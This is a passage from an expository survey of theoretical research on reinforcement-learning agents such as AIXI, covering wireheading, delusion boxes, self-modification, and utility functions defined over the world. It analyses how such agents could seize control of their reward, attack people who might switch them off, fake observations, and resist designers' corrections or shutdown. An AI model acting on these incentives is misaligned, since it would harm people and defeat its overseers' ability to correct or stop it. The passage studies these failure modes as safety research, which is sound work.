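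The agent would keep reducing the risk of losing reward, however small, because its objective contains no penalty for using effort or energy. A person would eventually decide that the remaining risk was too small to be worth the effort. Cohen says that if the agent could raise its chance of receiving maximum reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, it would do so. That improvement is less than one in a million, but the agent has no better use for the energy.

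People need some of the same energy to live. The fifth assumption is that the agent has some way to take control of that energy, and the sixth is that it beats people who try to stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would leave people no energy for things like growing food.

The podcast's hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked whether several AI agents might keep one another in check. Cohen replied that if the overseers are also advanced reward-seekers, a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could share defences against asteroids. Cohen expects that if designers gave them directly opposed goals, one would eventually gain an advantage,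 for example by convincing people that the other was untrustworthy. These replies assume that the overseers also want to seize their reward. An overseer that cared only about its next few rewards might have little reason to accept the offer.

The argument also implies that a less capable agent would behave well. Cohen says an agent that can't take over would lose reward by doing anything that looks bad, because people would shut it down. Good behaviour from such an agent is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if it became capable enough to keep control of its reward.

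## What does an agent do once it controls its reward?

An agent that has secured the maximum reward might sit idle or work hard to defend its supply. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that it will defend the supply. Hutter had taken a different view in his 2005 book, in a passage that also appears in his 2003 report. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers, but that any intelligence superior to ours could do this, so the problem is not specific to AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. Hutter thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, "just as most humans don't take hard drugs".

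### The comparison with hard drugs

The comparison works only if faking reward makes it harder to stay alive. For a person it often does, because a drug impairs judgement. Suppose a robot's reward is its battery level, which averages 0.7, and the robot plans 1,000 steps ahead. Leaving the reward alone is worth 700. If the robot sets its reward to 1 and stops recharging, the battery runs flat after 50 steps and it gets 50. But it can also set its reward to 1 and keep recharging, which is worth 1,000. As long as the robot has a battery gauge that it leaves alone, it loses no information by faking the reward. Hutter's argument therefore gives AIXI a reason to hack its reward carefully, but not a reason to refrain. The argument is stronger for a robot with no gauge, whose reward is its only sign that the battery is low.

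Hutter has moved away from this view. In his survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain let loose in society and asks whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He answers "likely no", since death would make the long-term reward small, but refers the reader to Ring and Orseau. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) wrote that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain arbitrary power, including power over people, so that it can intervene in its own reward.

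In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) had already taken the opposing view, arguing that an agent that rewards itself would keep acquiring resources and freeing itself from interference, because its goal is to maximise expected reward and both make future reward more secure. Since that goal does not match human goals, Dewey expected such agents to come into conflict with people often.

### Is there anything left to gain?

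People arguing about AIXI online have predicted three things it might do after seizing the button that controls its reward: press the button and do nothing else, fly somewhere with plenty of solar power and press it there, or kill everyone who could ever switch it off. The argument for the first is that every plan that includes pressing the button brings the same maximum reward, so none of these plans is better than another.

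That would be right if pressing the button guaranteed the reward. Suppose instead that at each step there is a probability $p$ that the agent loses control of its reward for good and gets nothing from then on. Over the next $n$ steps it can expect

$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-p)^k$$

which is less than $n$ whenever $p$ is above 0. The table gives $V$ for an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead.

| Chance of losing control at each step | Expected reward over 1,000 steps |
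|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 632 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 952 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 995 |
| 0 | 1,000 |

All these agents receive a reward of 1 now, but their expected total rewards differ a lot. The dispute comes from confusing the maximum reward at one step with the maximum expected total. Each tenfold cut in the risk increases the expected total, though by less than the previous cut.

An agent that controls its reward has a reason to do more than collect it if it sees some chance of losing that reward within its horizon, and if some available action lowers that chance by enough to outweigh any reward the action gives up. Under the universal prior, the agent always sees some chance of loss, since it never rules out every world in which the reward stops. In the delusion-box model, defending the reward need not reduce it, because the agent can lock the door while it fakes its reward. But there may be no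 action that helps. An agent that believed nothing it did could affect the box would have no reason to choose one action over another.

Even an agent that was certain of its reward might not stay inactive. The equations don't rank inaction above other actions, so the agent would do whatever its tie-breaking rule put first, and that could be harmful.

Whether a defensive agent would hide or attack depends on the odds. Suppose that hiding leaves a 1 in 10,000 risk per step of losing the reward for good, while an attack on everyone who might interfere either removes all risk or, if it fails, ends the reward at once. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, hiding has an expected reward of about 952 out of a possible 1,000, so the agent attacks only if it is more than 95% sure of winning. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, hiding has an expected reward of about 6,321 out of a possible 10,000, so a 64% chance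 of winning is enough. In this example, an agent with a longer horizon is therefore more dangerous, unless it can find a very safe place to hide.

AIXI can predict that an event will end its percepts and rewards, as Orseau's example of the anvil shows. So a different objection, raised by someone in the online discussions, goes too far in claiming that AIXI would neglect its power supply until it died because it doesn't regard any hardware as itself. However, AIXI can't represent an event that leaves it running but changes how it chooses. To study such events, we have to make the agent's code part of the world.

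### Why doesn't the agent rewrite its goal?

An agent that can rewrite its code could replace its utility function with one that is always satisfied. This seems easier than defending its supply of reward, since no threat could then lower its utility. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the companion to the paper on delusion boxes, gives a model we can use to check this.

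They divide the agent into its code, which is an ordinary text in the real world, and an imaginary device that runs any code instantly, even code that never finishes on a real computer. At each step the code outputs an ordinary action $a'$ together with the code $c$ that the device will run next. Writing $a = \langle a', c\rangle$ for the pair and $h' = hao$ for the history one step later, the original code values an action as

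$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

This equation differs from the earlier ones in its last term. The agent works out what the new code $c$ would do, instead of assuming that it will choose the best action next time, and judges the results by its present utility function $u$. An agent that considers adopting an always-satisfied utility function therefore predicts that its successor won't try to collect reward, and assigns that future a low value.

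If only the agent has access to its code, it has no need to change it, because its present program can work out and do whatever a better one would. Hibbard similarly shows that an agent will not choose to modify itself if it has enough computing power, modifies itself only for a strict improvement, and can be affected by the world only through its observations. Such an agent already takes the best actions. A learning system might still change itself without knowing what the change will do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments for several problems, including robustness to self-modification.

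### The simpleton gambit

The conclusion changes when the environment can read the agent's code, because it can then reward the agent for its code as well as its actions. Orseau and Ring imagine that a famous scientist, whom you trust completely, offers you an operation that will make you happy for ever but as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance of going wrong. They call this the simpleton gambit. For an artificial agent, accepting means replacing its code with a program that always outputs the same action. The agent can't earn the reward by pretending to be simple, because the environment checks its code.

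The reward-seeking agent accepts if it thinks the offer is likely enough to be genuine. It is sure to accept once the probability it assigns to the offer being genuine exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is its average reward if it refuses. This general bound is the same as for the delusion box.

Unlike an agent that has become a simpleton, one that tries a delusion box and fails can go back to work, so with a long horizon it will try even when success is unlikely. If accepting the offer to become a simpleton brings a reward of 1 per step when the offer is genuine and 0 when it isn't, and refusing brings $\bar r$ either way, accepting is better only when the agent assigns the offer a probability above $\bar r$ of being genuine. An agent that earns 0.5 per step should therefore accept only if it thinks the offer is more likely genuine than not, whether it looks 100 steps ahead or a million.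 It also has good reason to look for more evidence before it answers.

Orseau and Ring put a suitable version of the offer to each kind of agent.

| Agent | What the offer promises | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Maximum reward for ever | Accepts if it trusts the offer enough |
| Goal-seeking | The goal, which it can't reach otherwise | Accepts for some goals, after exhausting the alternatives |
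| Prediction-seeking | An easily predictable world | Accepts if it knows the world; unclear if it is still learning |
| Knowledge-seeking | A complex stream of observations in place of a simple one | Accepts |
| Survival | Nothing it can want | Refuses |

The learning predictor's case is unclear because it makes only a limited number of errors anyway. By the time it understands the offer well enough to trust it, the agent may already predict so well that it has little to gain. The survival agent's utility is 1 when its code is the original and 0 otherwise, so no offer can make changing its code worthwhile.

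The gambit also undermines the usual way of judging a learning agent, which is to compare it with an informed agent that has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent must undergo the same change. Both then take the same actions, so the learner counts as optimal. Orseau and Ring looked for a better standard but found problems with every one they tried. Informally, they hold the learner responsible for all the mistakes it makes after the change. No reward-seeking agent is optimal in every world by that standard, because an agent that always refuses the offer loses out when it is genuine, and an agent that ever accepts can be left with no reward forever if the offer is fraudulent.

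### When the world can rewrite the agent

In the companion paper, the agent's code could change only with the agent's consent. Real machines are more vulnerable. Orseau told MIRI that tampering with source code is easier than tampering with a human brain, and that future AI systems will probably face a huge number of attempts to modify them. Ring and Orseau therefore let the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it. The code now sits in the inner environment, and each action has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action and a proposal for the agent's next code. With each percept, the environment returns the code that will actually run. The agent is mortal in the sense that the environment can turn it into a program that no longer pursues its utility.

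Ring and Orseau begin with the survival agent, which explores to some degree because understanding dangers helps it avoid them. In Statement 5, they say that it will stop exploring in some environments. Their example is a world with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent alone, while action 0 deletes its code for one step and then restores it.

Once the agent is fairly sure that it lives in this world, it will lose about one step of utility by trying action 0 again. It could gain at most its whole horizon, if action 0 were the way to survive. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is bound to stop trying once it gives such worlds less than a 1 in 101 chance. An agent that values only survival can therefore be badly informed about what might kill it. If the world later changes so that action 0 is harmless and would even warn of a coming danger, the agent will never find out.

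In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau claim that under certain conditions the optimal reward-seeking agent, which knows its environment, behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. They assume that the agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton, which always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. They also assume that the agent can fake its reward and still see everything the inner environment sends.

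The argument is short. While its code is intact, the optimal agent sets the box to give a reward of 1. If something has replaced its code, the simpleton is in charge and the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so an agent that maximises total reward maximises the number of steps for which its code survives. (The match is off by one step, because the reward depends on the code that has just acted and the survival agent's utility on the code that will act next. Giving the reward-seeking agent one more step of horizon corrects this.)

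### How special are the conditions?

Ring and Orseau acknowledge that they argue from a special case, but believe it has a more general meaning. In their abstract they call the circumstances "reasonable". Some of the conditions matter much less than others.

The simpleton's reward doesn't have to be 0. Suppose that it gets a fixed reward $s$ at every step. If the original code runs for $k$ of the next $n$ steps, the total is

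$$k + s\,(n-k) = s\,n + (1-s)\,k$$

This rises with $k$ for any $s$ below 1, so the agent still ranks its plans by how long its code survives. The equivalence holds whether the simpleton earns 0.9 or nothing.

The equivalence between the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent fails at $s = 1$, the simpleton gambit, where the reward-seeking agent gives up its code and the survival agent refuses. It also fails if $s$ depends on what the agent does beforehand. For example, a robot that has taped down its reward button might have enough glue to fix the tape in place or to seal the panel that covers its code, but not both. A survival agent would choose the panel. A reward-seeking agent might well choose the tape if a wiped robot would go on receiving the reward, since its equations count future reward whichever program is running at the time.

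Statement 6 is therefore best read as a claim about agents that have to keep acting to get their faked reward. Ring and Orseau's agent has to, because it sends the delusion box a new program at every step. A real machine might find a way to set its reward permanently, and it would then defend that arrangement, but not necessarily itself.

The assumption about information removes any conflict between enjoying the reward and watching for danger. The statement applies to an agent that already knows its environment and does not directly cover one that is still learning. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that the learner's behavior will be similar and become identical in the limit. This is more a hope than an argument, since even the survival agent can stop exploring too soon.

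### Agents that have to look away

Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations when they use the delusion box, so they can't watch for danger while using it. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeking agent either to reach its goal without the box or to find a safe state first and use the box there. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing the goal without the box looks dangerous, it may prefer the box.

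Its horizon gives it little reason to protect itself, however. The goal-seeking cleaning robot can fake success in three steps, and each step of delay halves the value of that success. Taking one step to improve its safety first is worthwhile only if this more than doubles its chance of surviving those three steps, which is impossible if the chance is already above 50%. Once the robot has passed its test, it has no more utility to gain and so no reason to stay alive. Ring and Orseau's conclusion that these agents "become mere survival agents" is therefore too strong for this robot.

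It fits the prediction-seeking agent better. Ring and Orseau again consider a special case, in which the agent's code can only be the original or a simpleton that makes the box pass on the real observations. If the world is complex, the simpleton will make many prediction errors, so an informed predictor protects its code much as a survival agent does. A learning predictor faces what they call a "cruel dilemma" because it needs information to live longer but makes errors while gathering it.

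How often the predictor would look depends on how much looking reduces its risk. With the risks from the table above, a predictor that never looks and runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step can expect 632 correct predictions over 1,000 steps. If looking at every tenth step cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000, it can expect about 856, even if it is wrong every time it looks, so it would look. It would not look if doing so barely reduced the risk.

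Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeking agent can't be reduced to a survival agent. They start from a simpler relative that gets a utility of 1 whenever it fails to predict its input. If a simpleton receives only predictable zeros, this agent must keep its code intact to be surprised, but intact code doesn't guarantee a surprise. A survival agent would be content in a sealed vault with nothing to see, but a knowledge-seeking agent would get no utility there and would accept some danger to get out. The threat of death only makes it "somewhat more timorous". The companion paper supports this conclusion, since the knowledge-seeking agent accepts the simpleton gambit and the survival agent never does.

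### What is death worth?

Whether a reward-seeking agent protects itself depends on how much reward it expects after it dies. In a 2003 report, Hutter treated a robot with a flat battery as getting zero reward from then on. He pointed out that such a robot can't learn to recharge by trial and error, because it can't recover from its first serious mistake, so it needs some built-in ability to look after itself.

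In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that AIXI's equations already contain the same treatment of death. If the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts add up to only 0.98, because some programs stop producing output, they interpret the missing 0.02 as the agent's estimate that it will die at this step, meaning that it receives no percept and never acts again. They prove that an agent treats death exactly as it would treat an inescapable state in which every reward is 0.

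A dead agent's value of 0 matters because it stays fixed when a designer shifts the other rewards. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which plan an agent prefers, since every plan loses equally. But a dead agent receives no percepts, so it has no rewards to subtract from. Suppose an agent plans ten steps ahead and can either do honest work, which earns 0.4 per step on the usual scale, or die at once.

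| Range of rewards | Honest work | Faked maximum reward | Immediate death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

On the usual reward scale the agent prefers work to death, but if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same work in the same world is worth −6. Death is worth 0, so the agent now prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that, when rewards are non-negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids an action that means certain death if some other action has positive value. They also prove that, when rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Hutter had written in a 2012 survey that AIXI would probably kill itself if raised to believe in a heaven of maximum reward, but the later result does not depend on such a belief.

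The column for faked reward shows the effect of a delusion box. In the middle row, an agent that had to earn its reward would choose death, but one that can fake it has a reason to live and to defend its supply of reward. In the bottom row, even perfect control of the reward is worth no more than death, and death is better if the agent sees any chance of losing control.

All this depends on the agent's predicted probabilities adding up to less than 1. If a designer rescales them so that they always add up to 1, the agent no longer expects to die, and shifting the reward range has no effect. The designer could also include an explicit death state and assign any reward to it.

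AIXI's estimate of its own risk is unreliable too, since it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out undecided between a safe world and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. If it survives 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls from 50% to 11%, even if the world really is dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes. It can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent that has survived many real dangers while controlling its reward might therefore become careless about its own life. It wouldn't become careless about the button in the same way, because it can observe a loss of reward and learn from it.

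Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent designed to be suicidal would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of becoming superintelligent, and nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition for this to happen. Judging by the table, the whole reward range should stay below zero, say from −1.1 to −0.1, so that the agent prefers death even to a faked maximum reward. But the agent wants its percepts to stop for good, so if its designers would restart it from a backup, it has a reason to destroy the backup first, and perhaps to stop the designers too. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

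## Does a utility function over the world remove the incentive?

A reward-seeking agent fakes and defends its reward because its utility depends on nothing else. Several researchers have therefore proposed replacing the reward with a function the agent uses to evaluate possible futures itself. A cleaning robot would then compare futures by whether the floor was clean, and would gain nothing by taping down its reward button. This removes the incentive to seize a reward signal, but the agent can still gain by tampering if its utility function rates a faked future as good. Nobody knows how to write a function for the real world that never does this.

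### Judging plans by the present utility function

Dewey described such an agent, the observation-utility maximiser, in *Learning What to Value*. Its designers give it a function $U$ that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. The agent takes the action with the highest expected value of $U$:

$$a := \arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha)\; U(h')$$

Here $h'$ is a complete history that continues $h$, and $P$ is the probability that $h'$ will follow if the agent takes action $a$ now and its best actions afterwards.

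*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, explains why a utility function over the world helps. Suppose designers build the reward button into the agent, as a box that issues rewards for what is happening. An agent that maximizes the box's output will try to hack the box. The designers could instead have the agent use the current box to score each plan's predicted outcome, and choose the plan with the highest score.

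| Plan | What the box would output afterwards | What today's box outputs for the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewire the box to output 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent that chooses by the middle column rewires the box, and one that chooses by the right-hand column cleans the floor. Demski and Garrabrant write that an advanced reinforcement learner will work against every attempt to stop it from wireheading, but that with an observation-utility agent "the problem vanishes".

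That is true of hacking the box, but the delusion box is a harder case. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also applies a fixed function to its history, yet it still deceives itself because that function depends only on observations. Dewey's $U$ can also depend on actions, so it can give a low score to any history in which the robot programs the delusion box, and the robot cannot later remove that instruction from its history.

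### A utility function that has to detect tampering

Everything now depends on whether $U$ recognises the tampering. Suppose that $U$ is the probability that the floor is clean, given the robot's history. Before the robot sees any pictures, that probability is 10%. Its camera always shows a clean floor when the floor is clean, and does so by mistake 2% of the time when the floor is dirty. By Bayes' rule, one picture of a clean floor raises the probability to

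$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.85$$

and a second, if its errors are independent of the first, raises it to 99.6%.

If the history shows that the robot programmed the pictures itself, they are equally likely whether or not the floor is clean. A $U$ that accounts for this leaves the probability at 10%, so the robot gains nothing from the delusion box. But suppose the designers didn't think of photographs, and the robot hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. $U$ then treats the two pictures as real views of the floor and returns 0.996. If cleaning works nine times in ten, it is worth only about 0.9, so the robot hangs up the photograph.

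The robot may know that the floor is dirty. In Dewey's equation, its knowledge of the world goes into $P$, which predicts the history that will follow. $U$ then scores that history using the assumptions the designers wrote into it. A more intelligent robot has a better $P$, so it is better at finding histories that $U$ scores wrongly. One remedy is to make the utility function use the robot's own knowledge of the world, including what it has learned about cameras and photographs.

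### Utility defined on a learned model

Hibbard proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the internal state of that model. It usually can't be certain of the state, so it averages over every sequence of internal states $z$ that could lie behind its history:

$$u(h) := \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

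Hibbard based the idea on how people think. He wants his dogs to be happy, and when he can't see them, he infers from what he knows that they are probably resting in the kitchen. Watching a film fills his senses with things that aren't happening, but it doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs. He has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is either true or false. They change by the rules

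$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

where "xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The world is noisy, and with a probability of 1% at each step $s$ takes the opposite value. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. At each step it makes a true-or-false guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. The agent also has a simple delusion box, a switch that replaces the two values it sees with values of its choice.

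The agent knows none of these rules at the start. Its designers tell it only to match "the environment variable that is not observed", and they give it a temporary utility function that makes it study its world first. Hibbard argues that it will very probably learn the right model. Most of the time, the two visible variables repeat a cycle of seven steps, which two true-or-false variables can't produce alone because they have only four combinations. If the agent blinds itself for a few steps and then looks again, the cycle is usually at the step it would have reached anyway, so something unobserved must store its position. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidates for the simplest possible rules, and only the true rules fitted.

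### Why the agent keeps looking

After training, the agent can look at the world or use its switch. The value of $r$ is always the value $s$ had one step earlier, so an agent that keeps looking knows $r$ exactly and gets a utility of 1 at every step.

A blind agent has to calculate $s$ from the rules. Each new value of $s$ depends on earlier ones, so a single reversal that the agent doesn't see makes its calculation wrong at four of every seven later steps. Two such errors at the same step cancel out. The guess is therefore right when an even number of the reversals that affect it have happened. If $N$ steps could have contained such a reversal, the probability of a right guess is

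$$\frac{1 + 0.98^N}{2}$$

$N$ is about four-sevenths of the number of steps that the agent has missed. The table gives the results.

| Steps since the agent last looked | Expected utility of its guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.50 |

After 500 steps, the agent can do no better than choosing at random. The switch lets it observe any values it likes, but its utility depends on $r$, which changing its observations doesn't affect. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not use the switch.

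It matters that the agent's utility depends on its actions as well as its observations. If the agent had to ignore its actions when inferring the state of the world, it would treat the observations it had chosen as real, and it couldn't account for what it loses by blinding itself.

The incentive to look can also be small. In the example, an agent that misses one step loses 0.01, because its next guess is right with probability 0.99 instead of 1. Nothing in Hibbard's world outweighs that loss. A real robot might save more than this by switching off its camera for a moment, which would be harmless as long as it looked again when it needed to.

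The agent's incentive to keep observing depends entirely on the noise. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe. Every row of the table would then be 1.00, and whether the agent used its switch would depend on how it broke ties. Blindness would do no harm if the model were accurate, since the agent would keep guessing correctly. But an agent that was wrongly certain of its model would never discover the error. Hibbard suggests that the agent should continue to learn after training, by mixing its training utility with its final one or alternating between them.

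He also suggests including the agent's own machinery in its model, which would give it a reason to improve its ability to observe. This would make self-delusion even less likely, but the agent would also have a reason to add sensors and to stop people from removing them.

### Pointing at the right variable

In Hibbard's second example, a single variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent observes $s$ through its input $o$, which it can overwrite. Its utility is 1 when its action at one step equals "the environment variable that is observed" at the next. An agent that observes $s$ can predict it three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages $3.5/4 = 0.875$, compared with 0.5 for an agent that doesn't observe $s$.

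Those figures assume that the quoted phrase refers to $s$. The learned model also contains $o$. If the phrase referred to $o$, the agent could get a utility of 1 every time by setting its input to whatever it had just guessed.

| What the phrase refers to | The agent looks | The agent overwrites its input |
|---|---|---|
| The variable in the world, $s$ | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The agent's own input, $o$ | 0.875 | 1 |

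If even one of the designers' words is matched to the wrong variable in the agent's model, the whole problem returns, even if the model is perfect. Cohen's agent could use a piece of paper to find out where its reward came from, but no experiment can show which variable the designers meant, because the agent's model contains both the intended variable and the wrong one and predicts both correctly.

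Hibbard keeps the matching simple in the examples and assumes that it works. For a real agent, he imagines a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy. The agent would use a name, an address, photographs and medical descriptions to help find John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method can't work if the designers know nothing about the world in advance. Hibbard replies that rewards need prior knowledge too, because somebody has to know that the reward signal accurately reflects what the agent should do.

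That reply is fair, but a partly wrong match is more worrying than a missing one. Demski and Garrabrant warn that if an agent has to identify humans to learn what they want, object recognition that is only good on average could lead back to wireheading. A recogniser may classify almost every ordinary scene correctly and still give its highest score to a scene with no people. An agent that searches for high scores is likely to find such a scene, even if nobody would come across it by chance.

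Hibbard acknowledges that the two examples don't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. They do show that an agent that isn't a knowledge-seeker can have a delusion box, understand how it works and have a good reason not to use it.

### Learning which utility function is right

Designers who can't write down what they want might have the agent learn it. Dewey's second design, the value learner, considers many possible utility functions and has a fixed rule for how probable each one is, given the history. It scores a complete history $h'$ by the average

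$$\bar U(h') = \sum_U P(U \mid h')\; U(h')$$

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can check which. Suppose that a correct delivery adds 1 to the drone's utility and checking subtracts 0.02.

| How the drone judges its plans | Deliver without checking | Check first |
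|---|---|---|
| By the probabilities it gives the utility functions now | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| By the probabilities it will give them afterwards | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The drone is indifferent between the two destinations under its current probabilities, so it assigns no value to checking. It behaves sensibly only if it evaluates each plan using what it will have learned by the end, as Dewey's value learner does.

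A value learner judges the future by its future values, but it can't overwrite those values to make them easier to satisfy. The rule $P(U \mid h')$ is part of the mathematics it uses to evaluate histories, and it stays the same whatever the agent does. As the post points out, the average $\bar U$ is itself a function of the history. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a complicated utility function, and it needs to detect tampering for the same reason as any other.

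For example, suppose flying to the customer's home lowers the drone's score by 0.1 and flying to the workplace lowers it by 0.3. A drone that checks honestly has an expected score of $(0.9 + 0.7)/2 - 0.02 = 0.78$. If its rule treats any message that reads "the customer is at home" as true, the drone can send itself that message, fly to the nearer place and score 0.9.

A well-behaved rule prevents this by ensuring that no action can change the average probability that the agent expects to give to a utility function later. A genuine check is equally likely to move the probability of "home" to 100% or 0%, so the average stays at 50%. Believing the forged message would raise the probability to 100% every time, so a well-behaved rule has to ignore messages that the drone wrote. This gives the designers a clear standard, but to meet it, the rule must distinguish forged evidence from real evidence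 in every possible history.

The post is pessimistic about approximations. A real agent can't evaluate complete histories, so it would need a simpler utility function for the near future and a way to update it. Its example is an AI that has to pick out every 9 in a set of handwritten digits. People correct the AI's mistakes, and their corrections change its utility function. The proposed test for such designs is whether the AI would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains. An AI that scores its actions by the utility function it expects to have later might well expect to gain, because it could make people approve of everything it picked.

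The post's solution is to have the AI predict people's corrections with a model in which its actions can't affect those corrections. The model would be false, and the post calls this "weird doublethink", but an AI that planned with it would see no benefit in the button. The AI would be indifferent to its influence on people, though, so it might still influence them by accident.

### Changing people instead of the signal

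Demski and Garrabrant describe a related problem that remains even if an agent correctly identifies people and learns what they value. If a drug made people care only about taking it, an agent meant to satisfy people's preferences could give them the drug and then satisfy them with very little effort. The agent wouldn't have deceived itself, since people really would have the preferences it recorded.

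The designers could have the agent follow people's current preferences, and most people today would object to the drug. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and an agent that always followed today's preferences would ignore those changes. The designers would have to specify which changes the agent should accept, which is itself a question about what people value.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the general challenge as finding "stable pointers to value". Nobody can write down everything people want, so the agent needs to refer to it indirectly, but an agent that optimises hard tends to interfere with whatever the reference depends on. For AIXI the reference depends on the reward signal, while here it depends on the people themselves.

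### Three ways to evaluate a self-modification

A good utility function is of little use if the agent later replaces it. Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent judged its future by its present utility function, so it had no incentive to change it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when agents evaluate the future in other ways.

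Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. In their model, each action combines an ordinary move with a choice of the utility function for the next step. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per move on average when it tries to win and 0.05 when it moves at random, and weights each move at 90% of the one before. Continuing to try to win is then worth $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$.

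| Agent | Which utility function scores the future | Whether it foresees that its play will change | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | No | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because it counts the utility that its future self will assign. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the satisfied utility function is optimal for such an agent, whatever moves it makes on the board. Afterwards the agent may not care what happens to it, or it may care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop.

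The ignorant agent evaluates outcomes with the right utility function but predicts that it will keep playing as before. It therefore sees no difference between entering the command and not entering it, and may enter it by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant in this sense if their designers assume that actions never affect the agent itself, an assumption built into AIXI's equations.

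Only the realistic agent recognizes the harm, because it predicts that its successor will move at random and scores those moves by its present utility function. It therefore refuses the modification. Hibbard's earlier proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't need this assumption and covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. The realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but every version it actually becomes will make choices that are optimal by the original utility function.

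The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do and that its percepts don't depend on its modifications. The second assumption rules out the simpleton gambit. Everitt and colleagues state that their result does not stop the agent from changing its percepts. A realistic chess player whose utility is its reward won't change its utility function, but it may well reprogram the chessboard to report a win. Under the theorem, the agent keeps whatever utility function it starts with, even a bad one.

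This protection has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove any random exploration they built in, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. And if the designers implement learning by replacing the utility function as evidence comes in, the agent has a reason to turn the learning off. The delivery drone has this reason because, by its present values, checking is worth 0.48 and not checking is worth 0.5. Dewey's value learner avoids this last problem because $\bar U$ never changes and already takes into account everything the agent might learn.

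Both theorems also assume that each step's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous step's. An agent that instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead will disagree with its later self, as a commenter under the forum post explains. Suppose someone cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. After two years, the repayment will be within their horizon, so they will spend the third year worrying about it. Judged by what they care about today, their best plan includes making sure they never start to care about the repayment. An agent with a fixed horizon may want to modify itself for the same reason, even if its utility function is perfect.

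### AIXI with a general utility function

Dewey and Hibbard assumed that a best policy exists for the utility functions they considered. *Universal agents and utility functions*, another forum post, replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function and discussed whether utility has to be bounded. Wyeth and Hutter give the general theory, in which a utility function can assign a number to any finite or infinite history.

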